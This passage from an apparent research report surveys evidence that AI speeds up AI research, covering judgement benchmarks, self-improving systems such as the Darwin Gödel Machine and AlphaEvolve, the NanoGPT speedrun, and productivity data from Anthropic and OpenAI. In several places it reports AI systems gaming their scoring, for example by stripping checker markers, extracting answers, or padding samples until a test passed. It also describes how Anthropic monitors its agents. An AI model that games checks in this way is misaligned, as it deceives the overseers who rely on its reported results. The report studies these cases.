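The wins don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge didn't simply prefer suggestions from other copies of Claude. Handing the decisions over to Claude would still be risky. If we combine the 64% and 20% figures and ignore ties, Claude would win most comparisons only if the researchers' own moves were weak in more than about two-thirds of all decisions. A researcher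 can still gain from asking Claude for suggestions if they can tell which ones are better than their own plan.

The results of TasteVal, mentioned earlier, are more favourable to AI. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best attempt by any of 24 human experts on each problem. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so Opus 5.5 couldn't have won just by writing better code.

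Models did much worse in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which gave them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test that November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of them scored close to chance and one below it.

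With only 92 pairs, even a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, so the rerun doesn't show that judgement has got worse. But it is evidence that judgement doesn't automatically improve as models get better at everything else. The gap between the models and people is too large to be due to chance.

TasteVal and TASTE seem to contradict each other because they test different skills. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and the model sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next one. A poor choice wastes some compute, but the model can learn from it. In TASTE, the model has to compare two proposals before anybody has done the research, so it has no results to correct its judgment. A model could be very good at solving a given problem and still be poor at judging which problems are worth researching.

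The two tests also measure success differently, TasteVal by what the experiments achieved and TASTE by agreement with experts. Experts disagree with one another fairly often and may sometimes be wrong about which research would turn out to be valuable, so a model with unusual but good taste would score badly on TASTE. Nobody has shown that current models have such taste, though, and METR's November update suggests they don't. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

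The way companies train models probably explains part of this pattern. Models improve quickly by practising on tasks that a program can grade, such as coding and mathematics problems. A company can't easily train a model this way to choose a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

### What a fixed goal and a clear score leave out

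In all the tests that agents did well on, people had already done part of the research. They had found a problem worth solving, separated out a piece that an agent could work on, and devised a score that would rise if the agent made progress. Afterwards, they also had to decide whether the score still measured progress. GPT-5.6 Sol could raise its score by extracting the answers, and someone at METR had to notice this. The agents in Anthropic's supervision project reached 97%, but people then had to find out whether the agents' method worked on larger models.

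Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even without learning to set the direction, since that is only a small fraction of the work. If that fraction were 5%, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 20-fold. But the fraction may grow, because ten times as many experiments produce ten times as many results for somebody to interpret, and Anthropic says that its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. The company also suggests that AI may lack research taste only for a while, as happened with explaining jokes. The next-step test gives some support for this, but the TASTE rerun gives none.

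The results on judgement are also evidence against Tadepalli's assumption that research tasks are hard for AI because they are long. An expert can probably compare two research proposals in much less than a day, yet models that complete 12-hour programming tasks do this badly.

Better tests of judgement would follow research proposals through to their results instead of relying on experts' initial opinions. Models could rank proposals, and researchers could then fund some from the top and some from the bottom of the list and compare the results. This might take a year or more, and by then the companies would have replaced the models several times.

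## Demonstrations of AI systems that improve their own tools

In most of the last section's tests, agents improved things they didn't use themselves. An agent that made a small model train faster started its next task with the same tools and abilities as before. In other projects, the AI works on something it or its successor depends on. How soon the next round can benefit depends partly on what the AI changes.

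| What the AI changes | Example | When the next round benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Its scaffold | A better tool for editing files | Immediately |
| Low-level code on its chips | A faster kernel | When engineers install the new code |
| The training process | A better rule for adjusting the network's numbers | When somebody trains a new model with it |
| The model itself | A newly trained network | When the new model takes over the work |

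An AI that improves its tools doesn't necessarily get better at inventing them. If it finds a kernel that lets it run 1% faster, it can do 1% more work in the next round, but its ideas are no better. The process is recursive only if the improved system carries out the next round, and it accelerates only if that system also finds further gains faster than the old one did.

### Eurisko

Around 1980, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tried to build a program that could recursively improve itself. His earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics using rules of thumb he had written. It stopped making interesting discoveries when it reached concepts that those rules didn't suit. In its successor, Eurisko, the rules could also rewrite other rules, so in principle the program could improve the rules it used to make improvements.

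Eurisko is best known for designing the fleet with which Lenat won the 1981 national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Lenat had reviewed its output each morning and removed the poor ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. Eurisko too eventually stopped finding useful new rules. Lenat decided that it lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

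Eurisko was also an early example of a program gaming its own scoring. It rated each rule by the discoveries the rule had contributed to, and one new rule got nearly the highest possible rating by adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a language model to rewrite the scaffold of a coding agent. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, relied on tests instead. Each round has five steps:

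1. The system keeps an archive of agents. At first it holds a single simple agent, made of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
2. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes one new feature, and edits a copy of its own code to add it.
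4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the program discards it. More promising agents get more tasks, up to 200.
5. The program adds the surviving agent to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. This was about as good as the best open-source agent that people had designed. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one.

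The improved agents carried out the later rounds, so this is recursion, though only in the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the recursion mattered with a control in which the original agent made all the changes but was never changed itself. Gains in this control tapered off quickly, which is good evidence that the better agents were also better at improving agents. In another control, the system kept only its latest working version. It did worse, because a bad edit made later progress harder. With the full archive, the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents.

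The scores are somewhat inflated, because the system used the same benchmark tasks to pick its best agent. That agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The improvements did carry over to a different model. When the researchers switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed and wrote every edit, and the model did not change during a run. Zhang and colleagues left retraining it for future work because it would have required more computing and added complexity. A scaffold can help a model use more of its ability, but at some point the model's ability limits further improvement. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the researchers don't know whether a longer one would have kept improving. They report steady progress over the 80 rounds but do not report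 that improvement sped up.

This system also gamed its scoring. In a side experiment meant to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for.

### Changing how the changes are made

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at rewriting itself. This is plausible, since rewriting itself is a coding task, but an agent might score well and still be a poor starting point for further changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and changes its own tools during a task.

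The Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change its rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, which were part of how it improved itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the AI can also edit the procedure that makes the edits. This is closer to what Lenat wanted from Eurisko. Being able to edit that procedure removes one limit, but it doesn't make the underlying model more capable.

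### AlphaEvolve and Google's computing

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves other programs rather than its own scaffold. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve takes earlier versions from a database and gives them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini models, which propose edits. A fast model produces many ideas, and a more capable one adds fewer but better ones. The scoring program tests each new version, starting with quick tests to reject bad ones, and the promising versions go into the database for later rounds.

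Google used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| A kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| A kernel used to run a language model | 32% faster |
| A circuit in a future Google AI chip | Removed unnecessary parts, which a later design tool also caught |

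The second row is another example of Amdahl's law. If making a kernel 23% faster saves only 1% of training time, the kernel took up about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

The engineers' own work sped up much more. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning such a kernel used to take several months of dedicated engineering and now takes days of automated experiments. The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the tuning used to take weeks, so the size of the speedup is unclear.

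AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a faster way to train Gemini eventually helps AlphaEvolve. If Google put all the recovered capacity into AI, that and the 1% cut in training time would let the same chips do about 1.7% more work. If AlphaEvolve found another saving of this size every six months, Google would get 18% more out of its chips after five years. If each saving also made the next one proportionally larger, because the search had more computing power, the five-year gain would rise to 20%, so the feedback would add less than two percentage points. This estimate is generous because it assumes that savings don't get harder to find.

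Many such savings could add up. Google would need about 65 a year to match the estimated threefold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency. But AlphaEvolve can work only on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the mathematician Simon Frieder expects it to suit only a "narrow slice" of mathematical tasks. Setting up a problem can also be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

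AlphaEvolve would benefit more from a better Gemini than from a cheaper one. It did worse on a matrix multiplication problem when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model, and also when they stopped it from improving its own prompts, the only part of the system in which it works on its own methods. As a next step, they suggest training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds, which would make the feedback loop between the two systems much stronger. They call the current gains moderate and say that each turn of the loop takes months.

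A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The update lists many more uses than the original paper, including doubling the training speed of a large model at the payments company Klarna. However, it doesn't report a larger saving in Gemini's own training than the original 1%.

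### GPT-5.3-Codex and its own development

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published in February, calls this coding model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The claim is about a whole model, so it sounds much stronger than Google's. The post lists what the model did:

- Researchers used it to monitor and debug the training run, follow patterns during training and propose fixes.
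- It built applications that showed researchers how its behaviour differed from that of earlier models.
- Engineers used it to improve its scaffold and find bugs that affected users.
- During the launch, it adjusted the number of chips to match demand.
- It wrote programs to analyse data from early testing, and summarised the results.

These are real parts of AI development, and debugging a large training run can save a lot of time and compute. But OpenAI doesn't credit the model with inventing a training method, designing the network or deciding what the next model should be able to do. In nearly every example, a staff member chose the problem and used the model to work on it. Futurism's *Creation Myth* concludes that the model helped human coders with some of their tasks. This is roughly right but understates the recursion, since early versions helped staff improve the training of later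 ones. That fits the second of the three degrees of recursive improvement, in which AI does much of the work under human direction.

OpenAI doesn't report how much faster the work went, and we can't infer it from the finished model's scores. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from its predecessor's 64.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the score rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. Either result could have come mostly from people's research or additional training.

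One researcher wanted to measure how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex was getting done per turn. The model wrote programs to measure this, ran them on the usage logs, and reported that it was making more progress and that users were happier. The programs were simple enough for a person to check, but a company shouldn't rely on a model's own report of its usefulness.

### People and agents on the NanoGPT record

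Outsiders can't tell from company announcements how much of the work AI did. The NanoGPT speedrun, the public competition that METR used in its test of agents, is easier to study because every record comes with its code. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast by March 2026. Fairly simple changes, such as switching to a newly released library, accounted for a 21-fold speedup, and deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of 1.5.

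AI agents share credit with people for four of the records. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate in depth, though one agent noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. Most of the recent human records were no deeper, so four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. Nobody knows how much the human partners contributed or how many failed attempts came first.

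The speedrun also shows how hard it is to tell when gains have run out. The record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds by October.

METR compared agents with people by cost in its own runs, using what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget above which people achieve more than the agent for the same money. Agents often do better on small budgets because they find the easy improvements quickly, then fall behind as those run out. On NanoGPT, the agents' gains levelled off early, and the horizons were between $0 and about $3,000. A 1% improvement by people cost around $2,500.

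Agents have done better on another track of the speedrun, where contestants try to use as few training steps as possible and can change little except the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network's numbers) and its settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models and research tools, describes how Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks in the spring. Claude reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. But the agents had read and built on other people's submissions. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Its staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents.

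*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes how Prime Intellect repeated the experiment that August with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started at 3,290 steps and did not see the latest claimed human record of 2,600 steps.

| Model | Best after one day | Best overall | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 steps | 2,726 steps | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
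| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |

Fable 5 made up 82% of the distance to the human record without seeing anyone else's submissions. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over about the next week. Some of its late gains came from testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. Prime Intellect says none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The models mostly found the same ideas, and the better models tested them more carefully.

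In some runs, agents also built tools for their own research. Kimi K3 wrote functions to create variants of the training code, run them and compare the results, then reused these functions in later experiments. Its best run with this setup reached 2,930 steps, versus 2,974 with a standard coding tool. Results vary a lot between runs, so this difference may be luck.

In *NanoGPT-Bench*, the company Intology found that coding agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their compute on tuning settings. By contrast, Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports that an automated research system from the start-up Recursive Superintelligence set records on three benchmarks, including the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents, starting points and rules differed, so these results don't give a single figure for how agents compare with people.

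In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, too, some models gamed the statistical test by adding samples until a result passed. For the August experiment, the company fixed the number of test runs at eight and put the checking program out of the agents' reach. Hundreds of hourly audits then found no cheating.

None of these agents benefited from the training methods they found, because NanoGPT is far too small to do research. A method would improve later agents only if it also worked on large models and a company used it to train its next agent. This has already happened with a method invented by a person. Muon, an optimiser created for the third NanoGPT record, later helped to train Kimi K2. Its successor, Kimi K3, was one of the agents in the August test.

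## Records and staff surveys from inside AI companies

The NanoGPT speedrun covers only a tiny part of what it takes to build a frontier model. AI companies have records of the whole job, including every code change, agent session and experiment. They also have staff who can compare their work now with their work two years ago. But almost everyone at these companies uses AI, so there is no comparison group, as there would be in a controlled trial.

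### Eight times the code at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been a few percent before February 2025, when the company first released its coding agent, Claude Code. If anything, 80% is too low, because the count misses some of Claude's lines and includes files generated by other programs as human-written code. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

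The amount of code merged per engineer at Anthropic barely changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and in the second quarter of 2026 engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface through which other programs use Claude) by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned an engineer to the problem for that long, so the value of the fixes is the harm they prevent to the company and its customers, not four years of saved work.

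Anthropic also had a copy of Claude judge whether agents did what staff asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines, and in about two hours it found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. The success rates are less certain than this example, because a Claude judge might accept work that a person would reject, and staff may have changed the kinds of problems they give to Claude.

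### Code review as a bottleneck

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. Programmers normally read one another's changes before merging them. Someone who used to spend one day a week on this would need eight days to read eight times as much code at the same pace.

In response, the company now has Claude review code too, checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the website for its chatbot. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is useful, even though it would have missed the other two-thirds. But the test used code that Anthropic's engineers had written, and Claude may overlook the same problem twice when it both writes and reviews the code.

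Anthropic has also automated most of the checking of what its agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. One monitoring program checks every action before the agent carries it out. Another flags about 100,000 session transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. People see so little of the work that their attention doesn't limit its pace.

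### What eight times the code implies for research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July 2026 how much an eightfold increase in code might raise researchers' total output. He started with this formula, which is the CES function with an elasticity of 1:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one-half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable, and assumed that AI helped only with code. If researchers produce 8 times as much code and do the same amount of other work, overall output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

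Kwa's figure can exceed 2, the limit under Amdahl's law when half the work doesn't speed up, because he doesn't assume that each project needs a fixed amount of code. If each project did, Anthropic's engineers could at most have doubled the number of projects they finished, and so at most doubled their code. They merged eight times as much, so they must be using much more code per project. Kwa assumes that they do this because the extra code is useful. If it is worthless, the limit of 2 still applies.

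He then tried other values for the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. In most calculations of this kind the elasticity matters a great deal, but here it makes almost no difference:

| Elasticity | Speed of coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
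| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

Producing 8 times the code yields about the same total gain whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, code is a poor replacement for other work, so when coding gets faster, other work limits output and researchers move most of their time to it. They spend only a third as much time coding as before, so they have to code 23 times as fast to produce 8 times the code, but they have two-thirds more time for other work, which raises their output. At an elasticity of 2, code is a good replacement, so researchers spend most of the day producing it. They need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount, but they do much less other work.

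The match is so close partly by luck. A small change in the elasticity changes the estimate in proportion to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the factor by which code increased. That expression is zero when M = e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to the actual 8-fold increase. If code had increased 20-fold, raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 would have raised the estimate by about 17% instead of 1%.

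The share of time spent coding matters much more. The formula gives 1.9 times the output if that share is 30% instead of half, and 4.3 times if it is 70%. Kwa kept the share at half for simplicity and thinks a more thorough analysis should vary it.

Research speeds up by a smaller factor than researchers' productivity, because it also needs compute. Kwa used a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this rule, an uplift of 2.8 for researchers makes research overall about 1.8 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of coding.

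### Reasons the real gain may be smaller

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and they added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work (the middle of this range), the real increase is 4.4-fold and the basic formula gives 2.1.

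Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Kwa's impression is that the newer models don't write much wordier code than the older ones, so most of this later rise must have another cause. But he adds that people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which would let it become more bloated.

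Much of the new code could also be of little use. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. AI probably speeds up this low-stakes code more than the code that matters most. Adjusting for that lowered his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and also correcting for wordiness lowered it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

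The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, but they may not. If directing an agent is more fun than planning an experiment, they may spend more time on code than it is worth. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets more useful.

Kwa concludes that researchers at Anthropic probably produce about 2.5 times as much because of coding agents. His METR colleague Nate Rush accepts that a figure above 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measurement. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates that the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formulas would then give an uplift of about 1.6 for researchers and 1.3 for research overall. Rush also worries about who is counted in the average, because Anthropic divides its total code by the number of people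 who contributed any in the past year. A small group running many agents could account for much of the increase.

If AI also made the non-coding half 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from the original 2.8 to 3.2.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use agents. Its *Research acceleration* gave the first figures in September 2026, and an update with the same main title followed in November. In the table below, the July figure comes from Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування*, and the September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

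| 2026 | Daily agent use, median researcher | Daily agent use, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| July | $162 | |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

OpenAI charges customers these prices, but its own costs may be much lower. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the data and found the same pattern. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes this growth as recent.

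OpenAI also measures agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. By October, agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. The October figure is equivalent to about 8 agent-workdays per working day for someone who works five days a week.

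Running time doesn't measure what the agents achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the August figure adds together the running times of agents working at the same time, including those that other agents started. Other measures grew much less. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical researcher's agent output had risen 124-fold since December, while code per contributor was only several times its pre-2025 level.

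There are signs that the agents do useful work. Since January, researchers' daily requests for help in a main technical support channel have fallen by more than half, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. Presumably, people ask for less help because the agents are solving their problems. The number of experiments per person also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more compute by then, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

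### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without help. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve of success rate against task length allows a rough comparison between these rates and benchmark results. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% time horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. On METR's own tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and the leading models' horizons were doubling about every three months. Agents are therefore improving at real research work, but from a lower level and probably more slowly than on benchmarks.

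By the same method, the 80% horizon in October was about 16 minutes, which matches Naam's figure for OpenAI. His figure for Google is even lower, which suggests that the gap between benchmarks and daily work isn't limited to one company.

The success rate also depends heavily on the type of task. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

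| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Coding agents do worst at inference code, possibly because it has to run fast on thousands of chips without ever giving a wrong result, whereas an agent watching a training run mostly has to notice that something has gone wrong. Researchers may also do the easy inference work themselves in quick sessions and give agents only the hard parts.

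OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain some of the improvement since March. Suppose agents consistently succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from a fifth of the total to half, the overall success rate rises from 24% to 45%, almost exactly the increase OpenAI reports for two-to-four-hour tasks. Researchers who trust their agents could also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate and hide real progress. This effect is at least as likely, since OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before. The company could separate changes in the models from changes in delegation by giving old and new models the same sample of past tasks.

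In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction explains why this sounds far ahead of a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which agents succeeded. An intern that needs occasional correction can still save a researcher a lot of time, but the researcher has to be available to correct it.

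### Who has the ideas and who leads the work

OpenAI also asked its researchers whether people or AI had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers working on pretraining credited people with every central idea, though models helped to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but the idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

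These are a few recollections about two models, and people may not remember where an idea came from after a long conversation. Still, they are some of the most direct evidence on whether AI contributes more than labour. These suggestions went into a frontier model, while the models in the last section's demonstrations mostly found small improvements to small programs.

In its September report, OpenAI sorted the text that agents produce by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is partly because OpenAI measured text, and deciding what to research next takes far fewer words than writing the code to test it. But researchers also said that agents lacked research taste and produced work that looked finished but needed close checking. One thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

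Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's research AI leads. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI works closely with a person and can do large parts of a task. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work using Slack messages and other internal records, and found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

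The index measures who does the work better than it measures how fast the work gets done. If the 26% were a share of people's working time and AI cut that time to zero, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast, unless the remaining work sped up too. AI probably speeds up much of the remaining work, but the index doesn't measure by how much. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses of such measurements: companies have no standard method, and they use AI to rate AI's work.

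### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Several surveys have asked people directly how much AI helps them:

| Survey | People | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff using Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 | 2 times the productivity |
| Anthropic research teams, March 2026 | 130 | 4 times the output |
| Technical workers, February–April 2026 | 349 | 3 times the speed, or 1.4 to 2 times the value |

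*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports the results for Opus 4.6. The answers from 16 people ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, with a mean of 2.5. If one person who said 8 had said 2 instead, the mean would have been about 2.1. Anthropic had surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), but its agents could not yet take on most of a project.

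In the March 2026 survey, Anthropic asked staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was 4x, but the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, is more suspicious of the survey in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It thinks a real fourfold gain would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. It wants Anthropic either to say what it thinks the true figure is or to stop publishing such surveys, and would prefer someone outside the company to question staff. The complaint is fair, because by Greenblatt's rule a fourfold uplift for researchers would make research overall about 2.1 times as fast, yet Anthropic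 said the gain was well short of double. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless staff overestimated their gains or extra labour speeds up research even less than the rule suggests.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers gives a likely reason for overestimates. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and about value. One value question asked how many months people would need, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median for speed was 3 times, but the medians for three versions of the value question were between 1.4 and 2 times. When people are asked about output but think of the tasks they now do with AI, their answers will be closer to the speed figure, and METR suspects that Anthropic's staff did this.

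METR also examined the claims of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their accounts of their agents didn't match what it knew the agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in quantity rather than value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

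METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the organisation's earlier trial, in which developers felt faster while AI slowed them down, and this may have made them more careful, or too cautious. The other respondents weren't a representative sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who find AI useful may have been more willing to fill in a long survey.

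Changes in people's answers may be more informative than the answers themselves. If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, the growth between surveys is still correct. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. But they gave all three figures at the same time, so they were recalling the 2025 figure and guessing the 2027 one. Asking the same people each year would be much better. METR also recommends asking managers, who can judge what a team delivers and have less reason to think about how each task felt.

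### What researchers would give up for their agents

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation about two hypothetical trades. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute in one trade, and 40% of its people in the other, to keep the best coding agents for another three months.

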